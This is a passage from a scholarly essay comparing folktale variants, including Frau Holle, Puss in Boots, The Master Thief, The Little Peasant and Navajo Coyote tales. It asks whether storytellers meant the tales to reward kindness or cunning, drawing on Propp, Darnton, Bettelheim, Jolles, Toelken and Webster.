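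Distance and ethnolinguistic boundaries each independently affected how much versions of the tale differed. Lee (2013) reports in *Humans Swap DNA More Readily Than They Swap Stories* that about 9 per cent of the variation in the tale lay between populations, compared with less than 1 per cent for genes in earlier studies. Two versions told 10 kilometres apart by different groups, such as the French and the Germans, differed as much as two versions told 100 kilometres apart within the same group. Atkinson's explanation is that people tend to conform, so they ignore a stranger's changes and tell the story as their neighbours do.

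The biologist Mark Pagel, who was not involved in the study, took the result to mean that cultural groups can develop highly local traditions and norms. He may be right about traditions, but the study is weak evidence about norms. The variants differed in details such as whether the girls meet the witch by a river, in a cave or at the bottom of a well, which do not affect how a girl should treat her. The other 91 per cent of the variation also lay within populations, so a population did not have one fixed version. Uther said in a *Nature* article, which Scientific American reprinted as *Genes Mix Faster Than Folk Tales*, that he was "a little bit skeptical" of comparing variants without their historical context and manner of performance. Two performances of the tale could share every detail that the researchers compared, even if one was joking and the other pious.

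Outside Europe, collectors have found the tale across Africa, in the Arab world, and in India, China and Japan. It is motif k56 in Berezkin's catalogue, and Michalopoulos and Xue report that 169 of the 958 traditions have it. The median motif occurs in 18. Collectors have counted 234 variants in Estonia and 363 in Lithuania, though the Lithuanian count includes versions mixed with other tales.

### Which norm the tale carries

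Summaries of the tale differ on what the first girl did right. Macquarie University, where Ross worked, described her gold as a reward for hard work. Lee mentions manners as well as hard work, and the *Nature* article describes a girl who is kind to people and animals. Each summary fits some of the variants in Ashliman's collection.

| Conduct tested | Variant | First girl | Second girl |
|---|---|---|---|
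| Helping | Romania | Washes a sick dog and clears caterpillars from a pear tree | Won't soil her delicate hands |
| Sharing | England, "The Three Heads of the Well" | Offers an old man her bread and cheese | Refuses him a bite of her sweetmeats |
| Courtesy | France, "The Fairies" | Holds up the jug so that a poor woman can drink | Tells a fine lady to help herself |
| Housework | Germany, "Frau Holle" | Shakes the feather bed every day | Stops making the bed |
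| Obedience | India | Plunges into a pool once, as a holy man told her to | Plunges in again |
| Modest choice | Italy | Asks for a calico dress and gets silk | Asks for silk and gets calico |

Some of these acts help somebody in need, while others please somebody powerful. In "Frau Holle", the bread and the apple tree are helpless, and they give the girl nothing in return for her help. Frau Holle, who controls the snow, gives her gold for doing the housework and does not mention the bread or the tree. On a strict reading, the girl earns her reward only by serving Frau Holle, not by being kind.

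In many variants, the person who seems weak is a powerful being in disguise. The beggar in the Philippine tale is a fairy, and the hungry old man in the woods is Saint Joseph. A listener could learn to be kind to beggars, or only to be polite to strangers in case they have magical powers. Perrault's version makes the lesson even less clear because the two girls face different tests. The first is kind to a fairy who appears as a poor villager, while the second is rude to the same fairy when she appears as a princess.

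The Indian variant comes closer to kindness without calculation. A wife whose rival has driven her from the house stops to sweep the ground around a cotton plant and a plantain tree, although neither has asked her to or promised her anything. She also sweeps around a tulasi plant, but she bows to it first, so that act may be worship. In the Romanian variant, before the girl starts work, the dog and the pear tree promise to repay her.

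The tale does not reliably reward honesty. In the Russian "Morozko", a girl is freezing to death in the snow when Morozko, the frost, asks whether she is warm. She says yes, and he gives her furs and a chest of bridal clothes because he likes her pretty speeches. Her stepsister tells him truthfully that her arms and legs are numb, and he freezes her to death. In a Georgian variant, a demon whose head is crawling with worms asks a girl to look at it, and the girl receives golden hair for calling it clean. A listener may well admire the girls' tact or endurance, but both plots reward polite deception.

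In the English tale "The Old Woman and the Two Servant Girls", both girls disobey their employer, find her money up the chimney, and run away with it. The first refuses to open a gate, milk a cow or turn a mill, and the mill tells the old woman where the money is. The second does all three jobs, nobody gives her away, and she keeps the money. Since both girls steal, only their helpfulness distinguishes them, and the theft itself goes unpunished. The variants therefore all reward a girl for being obliging to those she meets on the way, whatever she does to her employer, which is narrower than rewarding good conduct in general.

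### Propp's donor and the purpose of the test

The reward could also be there mainly because the plot needs it. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), Vladimir Propp analysed a hundred Russian tales of magic and found that their events fell into 31 kinds, which he called functions, and followed a regular order. In three of these functions, a character Propp called the donor tests the hero, the hero responds, and the hero receives something magical, such as a horse or a ring, which he will need to defeat the villain.

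A storyteller who has to get a magic horse to the hero can have a donor give it in return for a good deed, or have the hero get it by a trick. In some of Propp's examples, the hero meets people quarrelling over magic objects, sends them running after an arrow, and makes off with the objects. Propp put this trick in the same place in the plot as a kindness to an old woman. If the two are interchangeable, a gift that follows a good deed does not by itself show that the teller meant to recommend good deeds.

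This applies well to some variants of ATU 480. In the Norwegian variant, the girl treads lightly on a hedge, milks a cow, shears a sheep and picks apples from a tree. Each of them later hides her from a troll, so the teller needs the good deeds to explain her escape.

It is less convincing for "Frau Holle". The girl never uses the gold, because her part of the story ends when she gets home with it. Propp himself noticed that some tales stop at the reward, and that the gift is then usually wealth instead of a magic object. His scheme also gives no strong reason to send a second girl down the well after the first has her gold, since the second girl's failure gives the heroine nothing. Her failure does show the listener what would have happened to the heroine if she had behaved differently, which a storyteller with a moral in mind would want. The audience also enjoys seeing a spoiled favourite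 get what she deserves, so the moral may not be the only reason for including the second girl.

The tellers' comments, which the tale-type index leaves out, are better evidence that they endorsed the conduct the tale rewards. Perrault added a verse about how gentle words are worth more than diamonds. In the Romanian tale, the father tells his daughter to be "obedient, humble, and industrious" because strangers will not indulge her as her family did.

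### Doing good for the gold

The reward is nearly always material, which makes it harder to argue that the tale teaches kindness for its own sake. The second girl already knows about the gold, and in "Frau Holle" she works hard on the first day only because she is thinking of it. In a Polish variant, she is punished solely for her motive. A poor girl gives a beggar her last coin, and from then on her tears turn to pearls. Her stepsister reluctantly gives the same beggar a gold piece. He remarks that he knows very well why she has been charitable for the first time in her life, and her tears turn to lizards.

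The Polish teller seems to mean that charity done for gain doesn't count. But anyone who has heard the tale before knows, as the stepsister does, what the beggar can do. It is hard to teach a child that generosity brings pearls only to those who aren't thinking about them, because the lesson itself makes the child think about pearls.

This is a real difficulty for the prosocial reading, but the tale can teach good conduct even if it teaches a poor reason for it. People commonly teach norms by praising and rewarding those who comply. A child who takes the bread out of the oven in the hope of gold still saves the bread, and may keep the habit after the hope has gone. In "Frau Holle" the lazy girl's motive matters mainly because it keeps her working for only one day, and nothing in the text suggests that Frau Holle would have refused to pay a greedy girl who kept working. Experiments would be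 needed to show whether children who hear the tale behave better.

The intended audience is a more serious limit. Some variants have brothers or cousins, but the usual pair are girls, and their tests are spinning, milking, sweeping and cooking. In a second German tale about Frau Holle, the lesson is that women must finish the flax on their distaffs by the eve of a holy day. The prize is often a husband. In Perrault's version, the prince reflects that a bride who drops diamonds when she speaks is worth more than an ordinary dowry. Much of what these variants recommend is what a household would want from a servant or a daughter-in-law, and a boy listening might not have thought it applied to him.

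Some tellers also meant the tale for mothers, partly as a lesson about not having favourites. At the end of "Saint Joseph in the Woods", snakes and lizards bite the eldest girl to death and bite her mother in the foot for bringing her up badly. In the Italian version, the mother concludes that the Madonna put dirt on her favourite's face to show her that she had loved the wrong daughter.

### "The Frog King"

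The Grimms' "The Frog King" (ATU 440) has an equally explicit rule but a very different outcome. Ashliman translates both texts in *A Comparison of the Versions of 1812 and 1857*. A princess drops her golden ball into a well, and a frog offers to fetch it if she will let him eat from her plate and sleep in her bed. She agrees, assuming that a frog can't leave the water, and runs off as soon as she has the ball. The next day he knocks at the palace door.

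Her father, the king, tells her, "What you have promised, you must keep." She lets the frog in and shares her plate because he orders her to. When the frog wants to get into her bed, she loses her temper and throws him against the wall. He turns into a handsome prince, they leave together for his kingdom, and nobody in either version reproaches her.

The king endorses keeping promises, and in the 1857 text he adds that the princess should not despise someone who helped her in time of need. But she resists at every step and gets the prince immediately after her most violent refusal. A defender of the moral could answer that she had kept most of the promise by then, if only under orders, and that the frog would otherwise never have reached her room. But the plot fits equally well with the reading that she was right to lose her temper. The Grimms' tale has no second princess who puts the frog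 gently to bed, so a listener cannot tell which part of the first one's conduct won her the prince.

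## The Master Thief and Puss in Boots, tales that reward deception

ATU 1525 ("The Master Thief"), 545B ("Puss in Boots") and 1535 ("The Rich and the Poor Farmer") all clearly reward deception. Their heroes lie far more than the princess in "The Frog King", but while her father makes her keep her word, nobody manages to hold them to theirs. The three types differ in whom the hero deceives and how much harm he does, which makes them useful for testing what storytellers would let a liar get away with.

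### "The Master Thief" (ATU 1525)

Standard Ebooks' *The Master-Thief* is an English translation of the Grimms' version. A richly dressed man stops his carriage at a poor couple's house and asks for a dish of potatoes. He turns out to be their son, who ran away years ago and became a thief. He says he takes only what the rich can spare, and only things that require cunning to get. His father answers that "a thief is still a thief" and predicts that it will end badly, and his mother weeps.

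Because the local count is the thief's godfather, he offers the thief three tests instead of hanging him immediately. If the thief fails, the count will hang him.

The thief must first steal the count's horse. He dresses as an old woman and carries a cask of drugged wine to the castle, where the soldiers on guard invite him to warm himself at their fire. They drink and fall asleep, one of them in the saddle. The thief hoists the saddle and its rider off the horse with ropes, wraps the horse's hooves in rags and rides away.

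Next he must take the sheet from under the count and countess as they sleep, along with her wedding ring. He cuts a dead man down from the gallows and holds the body up at their window. The count shoots it, believes he has killed his godson, and goes out to bury him. While the count digs, the thief climbs into the bedroom and imitates his voice. He asks the countess for the sheet as a shroud and for the ring to put in the grave.

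Finally the master thief has to steal the parson and the clerk out of the church. He fixes lighted candles to the backs of crabs and lets them loose in the churchyard, then climbs into the pulpit in a monk's robe and announces that he is Saint Peter and the world is ending. The parson and the clerk get into his sack to go to heaven. He drags them through puddles, which he calls wet clouds, and shuts them in the pigeon-house, where he tells them the flapping is the angels' wings.

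The count laughs at the theft of the horse and admits after the second test that the thief is clever. After the third, the count lets him go but banishes him on pain of hanging. The thief keeps his life and the wealth he arrived with, but he has to leave his parents again, so his father's warning was partly right.

Other tellers ended the tale differently. In Joseph Jacobs's version, the lord lets the thief live in peace (*The Master Thief*, University of Colorado Boulder). In a Russian version, the thief admits selling the horse and spending the money on gambling and drink, and the landowner tells him to go to the Devil (*The Thief*, University of Colorado Boulder). The Norwegian thief eventually marries the governor's daughter, but Xpress English points out that he beats his own father for refusing to ask for her hand. Tellers could evidently keep the thefts and still choose how likeable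 to make the thief.

### "Puss in Boots" (ATU 545B)

The best-known version of Puss in Boots is Perrault's *The Master Cat; or, Puss in Boots*, from his 1697 collection. A miller leaves his mill to his eldest son, his donkey to the second and his cat to the youngest, who expects to eat the cat and then starve. The cat asks for a bag and a pair of boots. For two or three months he catches game and takes it to the king as a gift from his master, for whom he has invented the title Marquis of Carabas.

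The cat learns that the king will be driving along the river with his daughter. He tells his master to bathe there, hides his clothes under a stone, and shouts that the Marquis is drowning and that thieves have taken his clothes. The king sends for one of his best suits, and the princess falls in love with the young man when he puts it on. The cat then runs ahead and tells the people in the fields that they will be "chopped up like mincemeat" unless they say the land belongs to the Marquis. The miller's son joins in the lie by telling the king how reliably the meadow yields.

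The land belongs to an ogre, who receives the cat politely and shows off by turning into a lion. The cat says he cannot believe the ogre could also become something as small as a mouse. The ogre does so, and the cat eats him. When the king arrives, he admires the castle, sits down to the feast the ogre had prepared for his friends, and after five or six glasses of wine offers his daughter in marriage. The wedding takes place the same day, and the cat becomes a great lord.

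Nobody in the story objects to any of this. The king never learns the truth, although by the wedding the miller's son does hold the castle, so the main lie has more or less come true. The ogre's friends dare not enter while the king is there. The field workers, whom the cat threatened with death, do not appear again.

Perrault added two morals. In one he concedes the advantage of a large inheritance but writes that "diligence and ingenuity are worth more than wealth acquired from others". This fits the plot poorly, because the miller's son shows little of either quality and gets his wealth from an ogre. The translation may be part of the reason. University of Colorado Boulder's *Le maitre chat, ou le chat botté* gives the two qualities as industry and know-how, and in Perrault's time the French word *industrie* could mean dishonest resourcefulness. A *chevalier d'industrie* was a man who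 lived by swindling. If Perrault meant the word this way, his moral fits the plot well, and he comes close to recommending the cat's methods.

In the other moral of "Puss in Boots", Perrault remarks that if a miller's son can win a princess so quickly, it must be because of his clothes, looks and youth, which "play a role in matters of the heart". The joke is about princesses, and perhaps also about a court where people judged one another by dress.

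Neither moral condemns the lying, although Perrault does warn about deceit at the end of "Little Red Riding Hood," where he tells young women to beware of charming wolves. That warning, like the one in La Fontaine's fable of the crow, is advice for people who might be deceived. The morals are fairly weak evidence of what ordinary French people thought of the cat, since Perrault was a courtier who adapted folktales for fashionable readers in Paris.

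### "The Rich and the Poor Farmer" (ATU 1535)

In the Grimms' *The Little Peasant*, the hero is the only poor man in a village of rich peasants. He has a painted wooden calf and asks the village herder to carry it to the pasture. When somebody steals it, the mayor makes the herder replace it with a real cow. The little peasant cannot feed the cow, so he slaughters it and sets off to sell the hide. On the way he picks up an injured raven out of pity.

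The little peasant shelters at a mill, where he pretends to sleep while the miller's wife serves the priest a feast. When her husband comes home early, she hides the food and the priest. The miller invites the little peasant to share his bread and cheese, and his guest tells him that the raven can tell fortunes. The little peasant makes it caw and "predicts" the wine under the pillow, the roast in the stove, the salad and the cake. He charges three hundred talers for a fifth prediction, that the devil is in the chest. The priest runs out, and the miller believes he has seen the devil.

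Back in the village, the little peasant explains his new wealth by saying he sold his cowhide for three hundred talers. The others slaughter all their cows and find that a hide fetches three talers at most. They accuse him of fraud and sentence him to drown in a barrel full of holes. The priest who comes to say mass for him is the man from the chest. When a shepherd comes by who has always wanted to be mayor, the little peasant shouts that he refuses to be mayor, however much people insist. The priest plays along, and the shepherd eagerly takes the peasant's place in the barrel and drowns.

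The little peasant then walks home with the shepherd's flock and says he found it at the bottom of the water. The villagers see fleecy clouds reflected in the water and take them for more sheep. The mayor jumps in, the rest follow, and they all drown, so the little peasant inherits the whole village.

Unlike anyone in "Puss in Boots", the victims here object, and they unanimously condemn the little peasant in court. But the narrator calls him "innocent" as they do so, and all his accusers are dead by the end. The word "innocent" may be a joke, since he has just cheated the miller, or it may mean that the villagers had only their own greed to blame for their dead cows.

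Hans Christian Andersen gave the hero a better excuse. In the Hans Christian Andersen Centre's text of *Little Claus and Big Claus*, the quarrel starts when Big Claus, who has four horses, kills Little Claus's only horse. Little Claus puts the hide in a sack and sells it to a farmer, claiming the sack holds a conjuror. He lets Big Claus believe that horsehides are worth a bushel of money, and Big Claus kills his own four horses. Big Claus then comes to murder him with an axe but strikes the body of Little Claus's grandmother, who has already died in the night. Little Claus props her body up in a cart, provokes an innkeeper into throwing a glass of mead at her, and takes another bushel of money to keep quiet when the innkeeper thinks he has killed her.

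Big Claus hears that grandmothers fetch a good price and kills his own. An apothecary tells him that this was wicked and that the worst punishment would be too good for him. Big Claus then ties Little Claus in a sack to drown him, but stops at a church to hear a hymn. An old cattle drover who longs to go to heaven takes Little Claus's place in the sack and drowns. Little Claus keeps the cattle and tells Big Claus that they came from the riverbed. When Big Claus asks to be thrown in to look for more, Little Claus does it. Big Claus complains repeatedly about the tricks, but no bystander reproaches Little Claus.

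The story is much older than either text. The Latin poem *Versus de unibove*, about a farmer nicknamed One-Ox, survives in a single eleventh-century manuscript from the monastery of Gembloux, now in Belgium (Wikipedia). His enemies are a mayor, a priest and a sheriff, whom the poem's translator calls wealthy and powerful but stupid (Dermark 2025, *A Tale of One-Ox (Part One)*). One-Ox also escapes drowning by persuading a passing herdsman to take his place. Thompson gave this exchange its own motif number, K842, among the fatal deceptions.

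### Darnton on cunning in a harsh world

The American historian Robert Darnton argued that tales like these gave French peasants a realistic strategy for living. He made the case in "Peasants Tell Tales", the opening chapter of *The Great Cat Massacre and Other Episodes in French Cultural History* (1984). French folklorists had recorded about ten thousand tales, most of them between 1870 and 1914, from peasants who had learned them as children.

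Darnton compared the tales with what historians knew of village life before the Revolution. In Crulai, in Normandy, 236 of every 1,000 babies born in the seventeenth century died before their first birthday. Marriages lasted fifteen years on average before one partner died, so stepmothers were common. Many families could not get enough bread. The tales contain the same hunger and stepmothers. A hero with a magic wand or a wish usually asks for a square meal, and one storyteller added napkins as a touch of luxury.

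Good conduct does not reliably get characters out of this misery. In more than half of the 35 recorded French versions of "Little Red Riding Hood", the wolf eats the girl even though she has disobeyed no one. In one tale the hero escapes with a princess only because he refuses to help a drowning beggar. In another, Death catches a man because he stops to help a wagon driver stuck in the mud. Darnton accepted that some French tales reward generosity and honesty, but he thought most recommend mistrust. Poor people had no weapon except cunning. In a shorter version of the essay for The New York Review of Books, he concluded that the tales' moral is that it is "better to be a knave than a fool".

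He did not think this made the tales revolutionary. A peasant hero may whip a king or marry his daughter, but he leaves the monarchy as it was. In "Puss in Boots" the miller's son becomes a lord, and the field workers have a new master. This may answer Bascom's question of whether folklore ever suggests destroying a society's institutions. A peasant can hope to gain by cheating a lord without wanting the system to end.

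Darnton used folktales to describe the world before the Revolution, but Hopkin points out in *Voices of the People in Nineteenth-Century France* that none of the storytellers Darnton mentions was born before 1789. Darnton argued that oral traditions change slowly, which is plausible, but he could not show that these tales had the same tone a century earlier.

Folklorists have objected more to Darnton's claims about national character. He contrasted the craftiness of French tales with the piety and violence of German ones, while allowing for exceptions. The anthropologist Jack Goody replied in *The folktale and cultural history* (2010) that folktales travel so freely that they barely reflect any particular society. He compared Darnton's method to treating "Jack and the Beanstalk" as a picture of modern Britain. ATU 1535 supports Goody here, because it includes "The Little Peasant", a German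 tale from the Grimms' collection that is as earthy and unscrupulous as anything Darnton quotes from France.

The more general part of Darnton's argument survives this criticism, because poor people in many countries had reason to admire cunning. But this part is harder to test, because if nearly every society had poor people and tales of successful cheats, finding both in France does not show that one explains the other.

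### Bettelheim and Jolles

In *The Uses of Enchantment* (1976), the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim argued that fairy tales help children cope with fears and wishes they cannot put into words. He counted "Puss in Boots" among the amoral tales, which do not ask the child to choose between good and bad characters. He thought the tale offers small children, who feel powerless, hope that even the least promising person can succeed. He believed children need this hope before being good can seem worthwhile.

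On Bettelheim's account, children learn confidence from "Puss in Boots" rather than dishonesty. That is a reasonable suggestion for a tale whose hero begins with only a cat. It explains "The Little Peasant" less well, because a story could reassure a child without having the whole village drown. Bettelheim drew on his clinical work and did not test experimentally what children took from the tales. Rousseau had watched children laugh at the crow and drawn the opposite conclusion.

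The best-known objection to Bettelheim is that he ignored history. Darnton complained that Bettelheim treated the tales as "flattened out, like patients on a couch". Bettelheim put great weight on happy endings, including the hunter's rescue of Little Red Riding Hood, but most French peasants who told that story told it without the rescue. If a tale needs a happy ending to be good for children, it is hard to explain why so many adults told versions without one.

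The literary scholar André Jolles had proposed a simpler explanation in *Einfache Formen* ("Simple Forms", 1930). In his view, a fairy tale deals only with how things ought to turn out, not with what a person ought to do, and it satisfies a feeling about outcomes that he called "naive morality". A listener feels that it is unfair for the miller's youngest son to inherit only a cat, and is content when he ends up with a castle. The cat's lies do not spoil the ending, because the listener is judging what happens to the son, not what the cat does.

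Jolles's argument explains why nobody in Perrault's tale objects, and perhaps why nobody reproaches the princess for throwing the frog at the wall. It also means that a happy ending is not evidence that the teller approved of how the hero reached it. But critics have found the argument circular. Jolles came close to defining a fairy tale as the kind of story the Grimms published, so he relied on texts they had selected and revised. The main evidence for the listener's feeling is the ending that the feeling is supposed to explain. Jolles also treated the joke as a separate form, so his account may not cover ATU 1525 and 1535, which the index lists under anecdotes and jokes.

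### Does the victim make the difference?

Even if listeners do not judge the hero's acts in general, they may care whom he cheats. The rule may be that a hero can deceive the powerful, the greedy or the monstrous, but not his relatives or anyone who has helped him. The table applies this rule to the Grimms' and Perrault's versions, and to the drover in Andersen's.

| Type | Deceiver | Victim | Victim's power compared with the deceiver's | Outcome for the victim |
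|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 | Thief | Count and countess | Much greater | Outwitted three times |
| 1525 | Thief | Parson and clerk | Greater | Spend a night in a pigeon-house |
| 545B | Cat | King and princess | Much greater | Gain a rich son-in-law and husband |
| 545B | Cat | Ogre | Much greater | Dies and loses his estate |
| 1535 | Little peasant | Herder | Similar | Has to replace a wooden calf with a cow |
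| 1535 | Little peasant | Miller | Greater | Pays three hundred talers |
| 1535 | Little peasant | Rich villagers | Greater | All drown |
| 1535 | Little peasant | Shepherd | Similar | Drowns |
| 1535 (Andersen) | Little Claus | Old drover | Similar or less | Drowns |

The rule fits the count, who set the tests himself and would have hanged the thief for failing them. It also fits the ogre, and earlier versions of "Puss in Boots" suggest that his being an ogre matters. Ashliman's *Puss in Boots* (2016) reproduces two Italian versions older than Perrault's. In Giovanni Francesco Straparola's, from the 1550s, the castle belongs to a nobleman who happens to die on a journey. In Giambattista Basile's, from 1634, the hero buys land with his bride's dowry. Of the three versions, only Perrault's has the cat kill an owner to get his master an estate, and that owner is an ogre.

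The tales also give some support to the part about relatives and helpers. None of the three heroes in the main versions cheats his family out of anything. The apothecary in Andersen's tale condemns Big Claus for killing his own grandmother, while nobody outside the quarrel condemns either man for lying. In Basile's version, the hero promises to preserve the cat's body in a golden coffin when it dies. The cat pretends to be dead, hears him tell his wife to throw it out of the window, and leaves after scolding him for his ingratitude. It shows no regret for lying to a king throughout the story, but it does not forgive the hero for cheating the one who helped him.

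But the heroes often cheat people who have just been kind to them. The soldiers offer the thief, disguised as a tired old woman, a place by the fire before he drugs them. The ogre welcomes the cat into his castle, and the miller shares his supper with the man who is about to take his money. If tellers objected to deceiving a benefactor, they must have meant someone the hero owed a great deal, not just a host.

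ATU 1535 breaks the rule more seriously. Darnton wrote that "tricksterism always pits the little against the big", but the herder and the shepherd work for a living and have done the little peasant no harm. A defender of the rule could call the shepherd greedy because he wants to be mayor, but if that ambition justifies drowning him, almost anybody would be a permitted victim. The old drover is harder to reconcile with the rule, because he isn't powerful or monstrous and wants only to go to heaven.

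An exception for self-defence would cover some of this, since both heroes are about to drown when they trade places, but not the wooden calf or keeping the dead men's animals. Propp's explanation for magic gifts, that the plot needs them, may better explain the herdsman's death. The herdsman provides both the body that drowns and the flock that persuades the rich to jump in. A teller who wanted the final trick had to get rid of him, whether or not listeners thought he deserved to die.

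## Coyote and Brer Rabbit, and what their tellers said the stories were for

The Grimms did not record whether the people who told "The Little Peasant" thought the shepherd deserved to drown. The evidence is better for some North American trickster tales, because tellers and listeners explained what they thought the tales were for. The Navajo of the American Southwest tell of Coyote on winter nights, and African Americans told of Brer (Brother) Rabbit under slavery. Both characters cheat and kill, but people described the tales as offering anything from advice on good behaviour to advice on getting by under a cruel master.

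Scholars have also proposed general theories of the trickster. In *The Trickster* (1956), the anthropologist Paul Radin published the tales of Wakdjunkaga, the trickster of the Winnebago (Ho-Chunk) of Wisconsin. Wakdjunkaga has no values and falls for tricks as often as he plays them, and Radin thought the tales followed his slow growth from a creature driven by appetite into something like a person. E. E. Evans-Pritchard argued in *The Zande Trickster* (1967) that Ture, the trickster of the Azande of central Africa, behaves as people secretly would if convention did not restrain them. Barbara Babcock-Abrahams (1975) described the trickster's disorder as "a tolerated margin of mess", which listeners value because it lets them see their own rules from outside. Vecsey (1981), in *The Exception Who Proves the Rules*, made a related argument about Ananse, the spider trickster of the Akan of Ghana.

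Like Bascom's, these theories explain how people can enjoy a rule-breaker without approving of him. But they describe the character in general, so they cannot show whether a particular teller wanted listeners to copy Coyote, laugh at him or watch out for people like him.

### Coyote, Skunk and the prairie dogs

In *Learning to be Satisfied*, the linguistic anthropologist Anthony Webster (2020) compares several Navajo storytellers' versions of a tale about Coyote. Coyote is trotting along and wishes for rain, and rain falls. In one version he wishes for water between his toes, then up to his belly, then up to his back, until only his ears stick out. Each wish comes true at once. When he reaches a town of prairie dogs, he wants to eat them and needs a trick to do it.

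Coyote pretends to be dead, and his partner Skunk gets the other animals to come look. Once they believe it, Skunk urinates in their eyes, and Coyote jumps up and clubs them to death. The partners roast the meat in a pit. Coyote then suggests a race, with all the meat for the winner, because he knows he is faster. Skunk hides, lets Coyote run past, and goes back to eat. When Coyote returns and begs for food, Skunk gives him the bones.

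Coyote and Skunk both deceive others in the tale, with opposite results. Listeners could conclude from Coyote's fate that greedy cheats go hungry, or from Skunk's that they would do well to cheat a partner before he cheats them, since nobody punishes Skunk for either trick. The prairie dogs die, though in most versions they have done nothing to deserve it. The plot supports both lessons about equally well, so choosing between them requires a reason from outside the plot.

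### Toelken's fifty years with the tale

The American folklorist Barre Toelken heard this story more often than any other from Yellowman, a Navajo storyteller in southern Utah. *Beauty Behind Me; Beauty Before* (Toelken 2004), an address he gave in 2003, describes how his understanding of the story changed over fifty years. He left university in 1954 to look for uranium, caught pneumonia on the Navajo reservation, and recovered in the care of a medicine man. Over the following winters, he listened every evening as Yellowman and an older man, Little Wagon, told Coyote stories.

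People smiled and laughed throughout, and they told Toelken that the stories showed everyone, especially the children, what normal behaviour was. Coyote did what a person should avoid, at least most of the time. In his 1969 article, Toelken therefore treated the prairie dog tale as a good-natured way of getting children to behave. Yellowman had told him that children who heard the stories would grow up to be good people and those who didn't would turn out bad.

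In *The Anguish of Snails*, Toelken (2003) gives his notes on how a family audience responded when Yellowman told a different Coyote story in 1956. Coyote sees birds looking around from high in the air and asks them for their eyes. They answer that he isn't a bird. After he asks four times, they lose patience and pry out his eyes with sticks, and he has to use two lumps of yellow tree pitch instead. The family smiled at each request and laughed hardest when Coyote screamed.

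Toelken thought listeners to such stories laughed mostly just before or after Coyote did something wrong, as if to say that nobody would ever see them acting like that. This is his interpretation, and people also laugh at slapstick. But it fits what Yellowman said when Toelken asked why the stories differ about coyotes' eyes. Yellowman replied impatiently that the stories are not about what coyotes look like. He said they remind people about their health, because people bring most of their troubles on themselves.

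Toelken changed his mind about the prairie dog tale after retranslating it with Tacheeni Scott, a Navajo graduate student who picked up many words that Toelken had missed on the recording. In 1981 they argued that the tale also had a serious meaning for adults, which Webster summarises as a criticism of greed and of wanting more than one needs. This excited Toelken, but he later admitted that to the Navajos "it was sort of obvious".

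A few years later Toelken explained his findings at a meeting on Navajo culture in Sweetwater, Arizona, where he was the only speaker who was not Navajo. After a long silence, Little John Benally, a singer and medicine man, said it was probably time to tell him what was really going on. Benally talked for an hour or more about how the stories refer to healing. In one, Coyote tricks the monster Yei Tso into breaking his own legs, then mocks him by saying that bones take patience to heal. The remark is cruel but true, and a healer can use it. *Coyote Poems* (Webster, 2004) quotes Toelken's summary of Benally's account, which says that a brief allusion to a Coyote story during a ritual can bring the power of the whole story to the patient.

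The prairie dog tale also has a use of this kind. Toelken reported that several rainmaking rituals allude to Coyote's wish for rain, and that prairie dogs are said to cry for rain. In the version Yellowman told, Coyote wants the rain so that he can drown the prairie dogs, so a ritual blessing can draw on a wish that is murderous in the story.

That night, Toelken discussed what he had learned with another medicine man, who quietly asked him whom he wanted to kill. The man explained that witches also used the stories and that Toelken's questions resembled theirs. When Toelken asked Yellowman about this, Yellowman answered, "We don't mention it." In a 1987 article, Toelken said he would not pursue the subject. The same story could amuse a child, correct an adult, help a healer and serve a witch, and Toelken never claimed that witchcraft was its true meaning and the lesson for children a disguise.

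Yellowman died soon afterwards. His widow, Helen Yellowman, who had adopted Toelken as a brother, later asked him for his recordings of the stories so she could destroy them. The family thought the tapes were dangerous to researchers, the natural world and themselves, according to the abstract of Toelken's *The Yellowman tapes, 1996-1997* (1998). Toelken gave back about sixty hours of tape in 1996. In 2000 he overheard Helen say, "I wonder why he didn't want to hear my versions of all those stories."

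Toelken had never asked her about the stories. As a young white man he had worried about seeming to pursue a Navajo woman, and he had assumed that mainly men told the stories. The Navajo trace descent through the mother, and he came to believe that he had spent fifty years studying the lesser of two traditions. He was sure that her versions differed from her husband's in wording, tone and above all content. This is plausible, since Zuni men and women disagreed about who was at fault in the story of the deserted husband. But Toelken had not heard her versions, so we cannot tell from his work whether a Navajo woman would have made the prairie dog tale about Coyote's greed, Skunk's revenge or something else.

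### John Watchman's chipmunk

John Watchman told the prairie dog tale to the linguist Edward Sapir at Crystal, New Mexico, in the late 1920s. His version contains a scene that Webster has not found in any other. Deer, Jack Rabbit and Turkey each run to look at Coyote's body and report back that he really is dead. Skunk then sends Chipmunk, who climbs onto the body and skips about, chattering "ts'os, ts'os".

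Webster argues that many Navajo listeners would have recognised this from a sacred story. When the hero Monster Slayer kills Burrowing Monster, Chipmunk runs out along the monster's horn to make sure it is dead and makes the same sound to report that the danger is over. As a reward, he is allowed to paint the stripes on his face and body with the monster's blood. In Watchman's tale, Chipmunk gives the same signal but is wrong, and he and the other animals die as a result. Webster thinks the scene suggests that the old assurances have failed and the world is no longer safe, and that Watchman may have been commenting on this to Sapir or to some future audience.

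If Webster is right, Watchman's lesson was for the animals who trusted what they saw, as La Fontaine's was for the crow. Yellowman's lesson was for anyone tempted to behave like Coyote. Watchman left no explanation, so the evidence for his intention is weaker than for Yellowman's. Webster relies on the shared scene and the sound of the words, and mentions that Blackhorse Mitchell, the Navajo writer who translated the tale with him, and other Navajos found the scene compelling.

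Webster deliberately does not give a definitive interpretation. Navajo speakers he knows often prefer to leave a moral unstated, because people take it more seriously when they work it out themselves. One friend told him that the strongest Coyote stories were quick allusions in conversation, made when somebody's behaviour called for one, rather than the full tales told on winter nights. If so, the moral depends on the occasion as well as the teller. Mentioning Coyote and the bones to a greedy cousin makes a different point from mentioning Chipmunk to a cousin about to sign a contract.

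Some Navajo explanations are more favourable to cleverness than the lesson for children suggests. One man told the anthropologist W. W. Hill, in a remark published in 1945, that the old men told these stories to make the young think, the way Rabbit did when he worked out how to get rid of Coyote. The poet Rex Lee Jim told Webster that Coyote represents curiosity and taking risks, and that he sometimes gets hurt and sometimes succeeds. Toelken doubted that "trickster" was the right word, since Coyote seldom tricks anyone and is also a sacred creator. A parent can tell a child not to be greedy like Coyote without thinking Coyote is all bad.

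### Brer Rabbit and the Tar Baby

The best-known African American trickster tale is "The Tar Baby" (ATU 175). In the most familiar version, Brer Fox shapes a figure out of tar and turpentine and sets it by the road. Brer Rabbit wishes it good morning and takes offence when it doesn't reply. He hits it to teach it manners, and his fist sticks, then his other fist, his feet and his head. Fox comes out laughing and wonders how to kill him. Rabbit says Fox can roast, hang, drown or skin him, but begs not to be thrown into the briar patch. Fox wants to hurt him as much as possible, so he throws him in. A little later Rabbit calls out cheerfully from up the hill that he grew up in a briar patch.

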